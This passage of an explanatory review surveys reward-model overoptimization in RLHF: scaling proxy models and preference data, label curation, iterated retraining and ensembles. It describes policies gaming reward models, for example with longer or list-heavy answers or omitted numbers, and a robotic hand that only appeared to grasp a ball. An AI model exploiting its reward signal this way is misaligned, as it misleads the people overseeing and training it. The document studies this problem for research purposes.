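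The study with the largest proxy has one of the smallest size gaps between proxy and gold model. Its gold model and proxies also come from the same family, so some of the gain between 8 and 14 billion parameters may come from the larger proxy imitating the gold model more closely. At the ratio Aouad and colleagues used, a 32-billion-parameter proxy would need a gold model of about 560 billion parameters. Even a gold model that large might share some of the proxy's errors, because models of different sizes are often trained on much the same text.

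Human judges could replace the gold model in a smaller best-of-n experiment and compare the responses chosen by a 3-billion-parameter reward model with those chosen by a 30-billion-parameter one. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a 55% preference for one model's choices with 80% probability takes about 800 judgments at each value of n. Repeating this at five values of n would take about 4,000 judgments and show whether the larger model's advantage grows with optimization. To find the n at which each model's choices are best, the researchers would also need to compare its choices at different values of n.

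## Datasets of millions of comparisons

The gold-reward experiments stopped at 300,000 comparisons, but developers can now download datasets more than a hundred times as large. Over this range, the square-root-of-log law predicts a useful further gain, while a curve that levels off predicts almost none.

### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) scaled up the forum-vote training that Askell and colleagues had introduced. They took questions from Stack Exchange, sampled two answers with different vote totals, and labelled the one with more votes as better. This gave about 15 million pairs. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each only once.

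They then measured loss on 12 test sets from other sources. Three contain deliberately flawed responses, such as good answers with factual errors inserted, or well-written answers that are off topic. Six have known correct answers in programming, mathematics, science and instruction-following. The other three record the subjective preferences of LMArena visitors, trained annotators and GPT-4. The next table shows how loss changed as the training data grew.

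| Tests | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed responses (3) | Fell on all 3 | Fell on all 3 | Fell on all 3 |
| Correct answers (6) | Improved on none | Fell weakly on 2, rose on at least 2 | Fell on all 6 |
| Subjective preferences (3) | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

On the flawed responses, loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same percentage. Wang and colleagues published the losses only as plots, but they reported accuracy of around 90% for the models on two of these three tests.

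The 7-billion-parameter model got worse on the science questions in GPQA and on one of the programming tests. Overconfidence could be the cause, because if a model cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones but its scores keep moving further apart, its loss rises while its accuracy stays the same. Whatever the cause, a developer with a small reward model cannot assume that more forum data will help with hard questions.

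### Why the subjective tests showed no trend

Wang and colleagues think style is partly responsible. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length. On held-out forum pairs, accuracy was 82% when the longer answer had won and only 57% when the shorter one had. With more data, accuracy rose steadily on pairs where the shorter answer had won and stayed about the same on the others, so the models relied less on length. Many LMArena voters and GPT-4 favor long or heavily formatted answers, so a reward model that stops rewarding style can become worse at predicting their preferences.

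To check this, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted each preference from the difference in reward and differences in length, lists, headers and bold text. After controlling for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests. More training data still did not lower the loss, and the researchers leave the reason open. Style cannot be the whole explanation, because the loss on the trained annotators' preferences did not trend downward either, and controlling for style barely changed those results.

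The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling by generating 256 answers to each question with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and using WorldPM checkpoints to select the best. AI judges then rated the selected answers on two benchmarks. The 72-billion-parameter model's selections improved until about 10 million training pairs on Arena Hard, but were best at 0.6 million on AlpacaEval.

The judges' instructions probably explain much of this gap. Arena Hard's judge is instructed to favor helpful, relevant and concise answers, while AlpacaEval's is instructed to choose the best output from a human perspective and tends to prefer longer ones. WorldPM picked shorter answers as training continued. The amount of data that seems to be enough can therefore differ by a factor of about 17 depending on the judge. The choice of gold model could matter just as much in a gold-model experiment.

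### A sudden drop near 12.6 million pairs

The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model fell smoothly for most of the run, then dropped abruptly at about 12.6 million pairs. The gradients spiked at the same moment and quickly settled. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model found a more general way to represent preferences.

Because the model saw each pair only once, it could not have lowered its loss by memorizing repeated pairs. But this was a single run, and an unstable update or a change in the incoming data could also cause a sudden drop. The other results did not improve suddenly at the same point. Best-of-256 scores on Arena Hard had stopped improving by about 10 million pairs, and training on 5 million gave most of the benefit for later fine-tuning. A developer would have little reason to collect 12 million pairs in the hope of a similar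 drop.

### What remains after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also tested training on forum votes before fine-tuning on three public datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. They describe all three as human preference data, although language models supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, the dataset of about 100,000. For each dataset, they fine-tuned one model that had trained on the forum votes and one that had not.

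The table shows how many percentage points the forum stage added to the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged over the tests in each group after controlling for style.

| Fine-tuning comparisons | Correct answers (8 tests) | Flawed responses (3 tests) | Subjective preferences (3 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | +5.2 | +3.4 | +1.2 |
| 100,000 | +3.3 | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| 800,000 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

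The forum stage helped most when there was little other data. With only 7,000 further comparisons, the model first trained on the forum pairs scored 77.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 72.8% for the model trained on UltraFeedback alone. Training on the 800,000 comparisons without any forum data gave a score of 79.4%, so a much smaller dataset closer to the target task could still do better than 15 million forum votes.

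The 72-billion-parameter model lost its advantage on flawed responses once the fine-tuning set reached 100,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that later training disrupts what the model learned about these flaws and moves its accuracy towards the level the fine-tuning data supports. The 7-billion-parameter model kept an advantage of at least one point with all three datasets. For the largest reward model, the last dataset in training seems to matter more for detecting flaws than the total number of comparisons.

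The researchers also trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's in-house preference data, one with the forum stage and one without, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. On internal benchmarks, the forum stage raised the policy's coding score from 56.6 to 64.5 and its creative-writing score from 73.5 to 78.1.

### The same pairs with better labels

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that simply adding preference pairs can leave a reward model almost no better. They gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking the labels. They then trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the pairs they kept.

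The checking had two stages. In the first, people verified a sample using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled further pairs by following similar human-verified examples. After each round, the researchers looked for more pairs like those their current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, they used reward models and language models to check millions of pairs without human annotators.

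To separate the effect of data quantity from that of curation, they trained reward models after each of the eight rounds of the first stage, using an early, 16-million-pair version of the collection. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Treatment of the labels | Before the first round | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels kept | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Doubtful pairs removed, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
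| Doubtful pairs removed, with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Wrong labels reversed instead, with human guidance | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The models in the top and bottom rows were trained on largely the same pairs, so most of the 11-point difference between them comes from the labels. In the second stage, training on another 12 million pairs with their original labels produced a reward model no better than the starting one. With checked labels, this stage produced the largest gains of the process.

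Adding pairs thus still helped even with tens of millions in the dataset, provided their labels were good. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks after training on the 26 million checked pairs. When Liu and colleagues added pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, with labels reversed, its average rose to 88.6. But returns diminished strongly. In a preliminary run, a model of this size outscored the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, after training on about 290,000 checked pairs, roughly the size of the largest dataset Aouad and colleagues used.

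Merging datasets without checking them did not help either. A reward model trained on nearly all the popular public datasets averaged 68.9, while one trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4.

The human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs.

These scores could partly reflect agreement among AI systems, because language models labelled much of the training data and automatic methods supplied many of the benchmark labels. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared their 8-billion-parameter model with human judgments on an internal test set, where it agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. This is reassuring, although people working to the same standards may have written both the training labels and the test.

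### Noise or disagreement

Wang and colleagues tried a simpler kind of curation on forum data and decided against it. They removed pairs whose labels did not match the ranking from an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model. This raised the resulting reward model's RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 for data from the question site Quora, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 for Stack Exchange data.

They then trained a model only on pairs that the filter had rejected by a small margin. It picked the correct response in 20.3% of RewardBench pairs, so reversing its choices would have given 79.7%. Random labels would have led to a score of about 50%, so the rejected labels were consistently skewed in the wrong direction and would partly cancel the other pairs in a combined dataset. This is one way a dataset can grow by millions of pairs without improving a reward model.

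Wang and colleagues think conflicting preference labels reflect real differences between people, and that filtering them trains a reward model to reproduce the filter's judgments. Liu and colleagues treat most of these conflicts as errors to correct. Their approach gives much higher benchmark scores, but a benchmark based on one standard of quality cannot be used to determine whether the discarded preferences were mistaken. The concern for overoptimization is that errors the filter cannot detect would remain in the labels it approves.

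### More questions or more answers

Public datasets also differ in how many distinct questions they contain. To test the effect of this difference, Hou and colleagues trained reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions. In one series they used all the questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from one eighth of the full set.

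The two series overlap in size; for example, 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 solutions each both give 55,000 solutions. At equal size, the reward models trained on more questions consistently picked better answers, by a wider margin in best-of-64 than in best-of-4. Varied questions may therefore help more as optimization gets stronger, although two values of n are too few to show where either model would peak.

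A developer may gain more from a careful community that answers many different questions than from a wide range of topics. When Wang and colleagues trained on 800,000 pairs from each source, data from Stack Exchange's mathematics board gave about the same results on general preference tests as data from the whole site. Data from Reddit and Quora gave clearly worse results than Stack Exchange data on all five benchmark averages.

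Hou and colleagues' result also matters for the square-root-of-log law, because Aouad and colleagues tested that law only by adding prompts, which was the most effective way to add data in Hou and colleagues' study.

### Weighting comparisons instead of counting them

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026), Driss, Frick and colleagues found a similar effect of composition in smaller datasets. They trained a reward model with half a billion parameters on LMArena votes. Adding 110,000 comparisons labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human-labelled ones did not improve the model.

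They then gave each comparison a weight that determines how strongly it influences training. To find good weights, they calculated how a small change in each one would affect the finished model's loss on a small, high-quality target set, and adjusted the weights to reduce that loss. With these weights, the combined dataset gave better results than either source alone. The synthetic labels contained useful information, but the reward model could not benefit from it when every comparison counted equally.

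Weighting also helped adapt general data to a narrower task. A model trained on about 155,000 human comparisons had a loss of 0.663 on science, mathematics and programming preferences, slightly better than the 0.693 from guessing. With learned weights, the loss fell to 0.557. For a calibrated model, these losses correspond to accuracies of at most about 62% and 75%.

Part of this improvement comes from the target set, which supplied about 6,800 extra comparisons from the target field. Driss and colleagues checked in a smaller experiment whether training on those comparisons would work as well. Using 250 of them to set the weights and the rest for training gave a lower test loss than training on all of them. Weights learned with the small model also helped a 7-billion-parameter model. They did not test whether the method works with millions of comparisons, or whether it improves a policy.

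### Flawed responses as a test of robustness

None of these studies tracked gold reward until it peaked. They report loss, accuracy, best-of-n results at particular values of n, or the final scores of trained policies. Liu and colleagues come closest to plotting a curve of gold reward, with best-of-n tests on problems with known answers. Performance kept rising with n for all their models except the 1.7-billion-parameter one on GPQA, but it might decline at values of n larger than those tested.

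Their policy training offers weak evidence that better data can prevent harm. They trained a Llama policy against their new 8-billion-parameter reward model and against an earlier one of the same size, trained on about 80,000 pairs. The policy's average score on four benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9 with the new reward model and fell to 31.6 with the old one. Training against the old model may have pushed the policy past its peak, or the model may have guided it poorly throughout, and the final score alone can't show which happened. A second policy improved with both reward models, by 12.3 points with the new one and 5.9 with the old.

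WorldPM's results on flawed responses are the most relevant to robustness because these responses look good, like those that optimization finds when it exploits a reward model. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models may be easy to exploit partly because they are trained on too little data. Their best-of-256 results support this for one familiar weakness, a preference for long answers, since reward models trained on more forum data selected shorter ones.

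Even if such errors fell steadily, the peak might move only a little. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores a fraction $f$ of the policy's responses above every good response. When $f$ is small, the chance that best-of-n selects one of them depends almost entirely on the product $fn$. Cutting $f$ to a tenth therefore lets a developer draw ten times as many samples at the same risk, which adds only about 2.3 nats of KL divergence. If $f$ followed a power law in the number of comparisons, each tenfold increase in data would add the same number of nats.

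The test sets contain flaws that researchers anticipated, such as factual errors and answers to the wrong question, but a policy can find others. During reinforcement learning, it can also make a rare flaw common. A reward model that catches 90% of the anticipated flaws could still lead a policy to produce the kind it misses.

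## Errors that a larger model and more of the same data leave in place

If a policy almost never shows a flaw at the start of training, comparisons between its early responses will rarely include that flaw. More of these comparisons make the reward model more accurate on similar responses, but optimization moves the policy towards different ones. With more data, the gold reward therefore peaks after more optimization, but optimizing beyond that point can still reduce it.

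### Quantity and coverage

A rough calculation shows how slowly coverage grows with the amount of data. Suppose an optimized policy writes only one unusual kind of response, which the initial policy writes with probability $e^{-K}$. The optimized policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is then at least $K$ nats. The 90,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' experiment contain 180,000 responses, so they are likely to include this kind only if $K$ is below about 12. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit to about 14. For a limit of 50 nats, a divergence PPO can easily reach, a developer would need about $2.6\times10^{21}$ comparisons.

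This is a pessimistic case, because a policy can also reach 50 nats through many small changes that the data covers well, and reward models generalize beyond the responses they were trained on. But if the policy does settle on an unusual kind of response, collecting more comparisons from the initial policy is a very slow way to train the reward model on it.

Fresh comparisons between the current policy's responses cover its new behavior immediately. But a comparison only gives information about how responses differ, so if every current response has the same flaw, comparing them can't reveal that the flaw is harmful. It therefore makes sense to compare some new responses with old ones.

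### What retraining in rounds should add

Gao and colleagues' estimate of what retraining in rounds adds follows directly from their reinforcement-learning formula. If $k$ equal rounds cover a total distance $d$, each covers $d/k$ and adds $(d/k)[\alpha-\beta\log(d/k)]$ to the gold reward. Over $k$ rounds the total is

$$R = k\cdot\frac dk\left[\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right] = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

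A single reward model used over the whole distance would give $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, so retraining adds $\beta d\log k$.

With $\alpha=0.6$, $\beta=0.2$ and $d=10$, a single round gives a gold reward of 1.39. Four rounds with $d=2.5$ give 1.04 each, or 4.17 in total. The difference is $0.2\times10\times\log 4$, about 2.77.

The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds. In the example, each round would then peak at a distance of 7.4, and a policy that stopped there every time would gain the same amount from each round. The gains cannot stay equal for long, because a good policy has less room to improve and two excellent responses are harder to tell apart.

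The other assumption is that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues based it on their observation that $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, the distances add up when all the rounds push the policy in the same direction. Four rounds that each move the policy a distance of 2.5 in unrelated directions would leave it at a distance of 5 instead of 10. A reward model that corrects the previous model's errors could well push the policy in a new direction.

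### Four rounds with open models

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi retrained the proxy reward model over four rounds and compared several ways of carrying data and policies forward. In each round, the latest version of a 410-million-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it.

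| Comparisons used in each round | Where the policy started | Gold reward in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest 1,000 only | Initial policy | Stayed positive even at high KL |
| 1,000 sampled from all rounds | Initial policy | Slightly better than with the newest only |
| All comparisons so far | Initial policy | Highest, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| 1,000 sampled from all rounds | Previous round's policy | Average no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

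In the first round, gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. Training on only the newest comparisons prevented this collapse without adding any data, which is good evidence that coverage matters separately from quantity. The evidence is somewhat limited because this version had four random seeds and the others had eight.

Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, but by the fourth round it also meant training on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. The researchers did not train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the initial policy, so we don't know how much of the extra benefit came from having more data. A thousand comparisons is a very small starting point, and a developer who already has 100,000 might gain less from each round.

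Improvements leveled off after three rounds, and every version still showed some overoptimization after four. A proxy with 160 million parameters gave higher gold rewards throughout than one with 70 million.

The version that continued from the previous round's policy is the closest to Gao and colleagues' assumptions, and it did worst. Their formula also predicts that a round lowers the gold reward if it goes too far (beyond about 20 in the example above), so this result does not necessarily contradict it. But the policy's responses also became less varied, and later rounds could not repair the damage, so constant coefficients are a poor assumption once a policy has overoptimized. The versions that reset the policy avoided this problem, but they don't test the formula because their distances never accumulate. Wolf and colleagues did not fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each round, so the predicted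 gain of $\beta d\log k$ remains untested.

### Errors that come from pretraining

New preference data cannot correct an error that nobody notices. Developers often look for errors by comparing several reward models, but models with the same origins can make the same mistakes, which this method would miss.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much of this overlap comes from pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned five reward models from each, using different seeds. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons.

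Reward models' scores differed much more after optimization. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the gain in score was on average 89% as large under reward models with the same pretraining, but only 76% as large under those with different pretraining. The shortfall under differently pretrained models did not shrink with size. It was 20% at 220 million parameters, 26% at 770 million and 24% at 3 billion.

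Checking a reward model against another built from the same pretrained model therefore misses a large part of the exaggeration. Eisenstein and colleagues criticize Anthropic's earlier test for this, since it used reward models trained on separate halves of the preference data to check each other. Their own figures are probably too low as well, because all their models shared an architecture, a text corpus and preference labels.

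The next table shows how often summaries chosen from 64 candidates beat summaries from the initial policy, according to a larger T5 reward model. Each ensemble averages the scores of five reward models.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
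| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At 3 billion parameters, an ensemble of reward models with the same pretraining eliminated about 14% of a single model's losses, while an ensemble of models with different pretraining eliminated 32%. Coste and colleagues found gains from ensembles at every size, but the models in each ensemble shared their pretraining, so they may have missed much of the possible improvement.

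The table also compares using several small reward models with using one large one. Five 770-million-parameter models, each pretrained differently, did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model, though the five had slightly more parameters in total. Five that shared their pretraining did clearly worse.

### A later peak with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies with PPO on Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness. They varied the strength of the KL penalty, since a weaker penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point. The next table gives average scores from the larger T5 reward model.

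| KL penalty | Single, 220 million | Ensemble of five, 220 million | Single, 770 million | Single, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.02 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 2.32 |
| 0.01 | – | – | – | 2.25 |

As single reward models get larger, the highest score comes at a weaker penalty. An ensemble of small models that were pretrained differently has a similar effect. Weakening the penalty further still lowers the scores, although the drop for the 3-billion-parameter model is small enough to be noise.

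The larger T5 model was trained on the same comparisons as the models it checked, so it may share their errors. A prompted PaLM 2 model that was not trained on those comparisons found more cases in which further optimization made the responses worse.

Some failures affected every member of an ensemble, and averaging cannot prevent a failure that every reward model scores highly. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data. After PPO, they made up about half of the answers from policies trained on three of the five reward models, and from the policy trained on the ensemble. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

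### Why more reward models eventually stop helping

Suppose each of $J$ reward models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ with the others' errors. Averaging their scores leaves an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{J}\right).$$

Adding models shrinks $(1-\rho)/J$ but leaves $\rho$ unchanged. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that four real evaluators were worth about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, this corresponds to a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The true value for the four evaluators may be higher than 1.5, because they measured errors against another learned evaluator, whose errors look like errors shared by all four.

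Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error shared by all the reward models cannot be detected from their scores alone. If every model overrates confident answers by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers really were better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a human expert's judgment or an answer key.

Using evaluators from different model families doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average log-probability that four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, gave to the answer "Yes" when evaluating a solution. Averaging smoothed the reward during training, but the policy still learned to exploit it. The evaluators weren't trained on preference data for the task, so common preference labels cannot explain their shared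 weakness. However, one of the four was the policy itself, which made the group less independent than it could have been.

More comparisons weaken some effects of pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama favored words about individual achievement and freedom more than those built on Gemma, which favored words about love and relationships. The researchers then trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same comparisons with the same settings, and needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the difference substantially. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both with that much data.

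Christian and colleagues also found a large difference between published Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although the training method for those models deliberately preserved features of the original language model. Among the base language models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the difference between Llama's and Gemma's preferences for "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with size. The results show that a preference from pretraining can persist after training on a large preference dataset. But a preference for one of these words isn't necessarily an error, and Christian and colleagues did not optimize a policy against their reward models.

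### When the labels differ from what people want

A larger reward model and more comparisons can both narrow the gap between proxy and gold reward, because the gold reward determines the labels. But neither can change how well the labels reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to merely appear to grasp a ball, because the people watching had rewarded what looked like success.

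Random labelling mistakes average out as the dataset grows, but systematic ones do not. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. A majority of 10 labellers favors the correct answer about 17% of the time, and a majority of 100 favors it about 2%. More data therefore makes the reward model more consistently wrong. With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry model would score the wrong answer about 0.41 points higher.

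A larger reward model may still become more accurate than the labels it is trained on. If labellers usually prefer correct answers and make mistakes for many unrelated reasons, preferring the correct answer is a simpler rule than one that reproduces all the mistakes. A larger pretrained model is better at recognizing correct answers, so it is more likely to learn the simpler rule.

WorldPM trained its models on forum votes, which reflect popularity as well as correctness. Training on more votes still improved its largest model on every test with known correct answers, while the smaller models improved on few or none.

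Stack Exchange voters often know the subject well, so this evidence does not show that a reward model can learn to identify correct answers when most labellers make the same mistake. In that case, a rule that predicts the labellers' choices fits the training data better than one that identifies correct answers, and a larger model may be better at learning either rule. Hou and colleagues suspected something similar when their larger reward model did worse on general chat.

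Researchers could test this by adding a known bias to the gold-model experiment. They could label comparisons using the gold score plus a bonus for confident wording, train proxies of several sizes on those labels, and judge the optimized responses by the original gold score. Repeating this with different amounts of data would show whether larger proxies are less likely to learn the bias and whether they eventually learn it from more biased comparisons.
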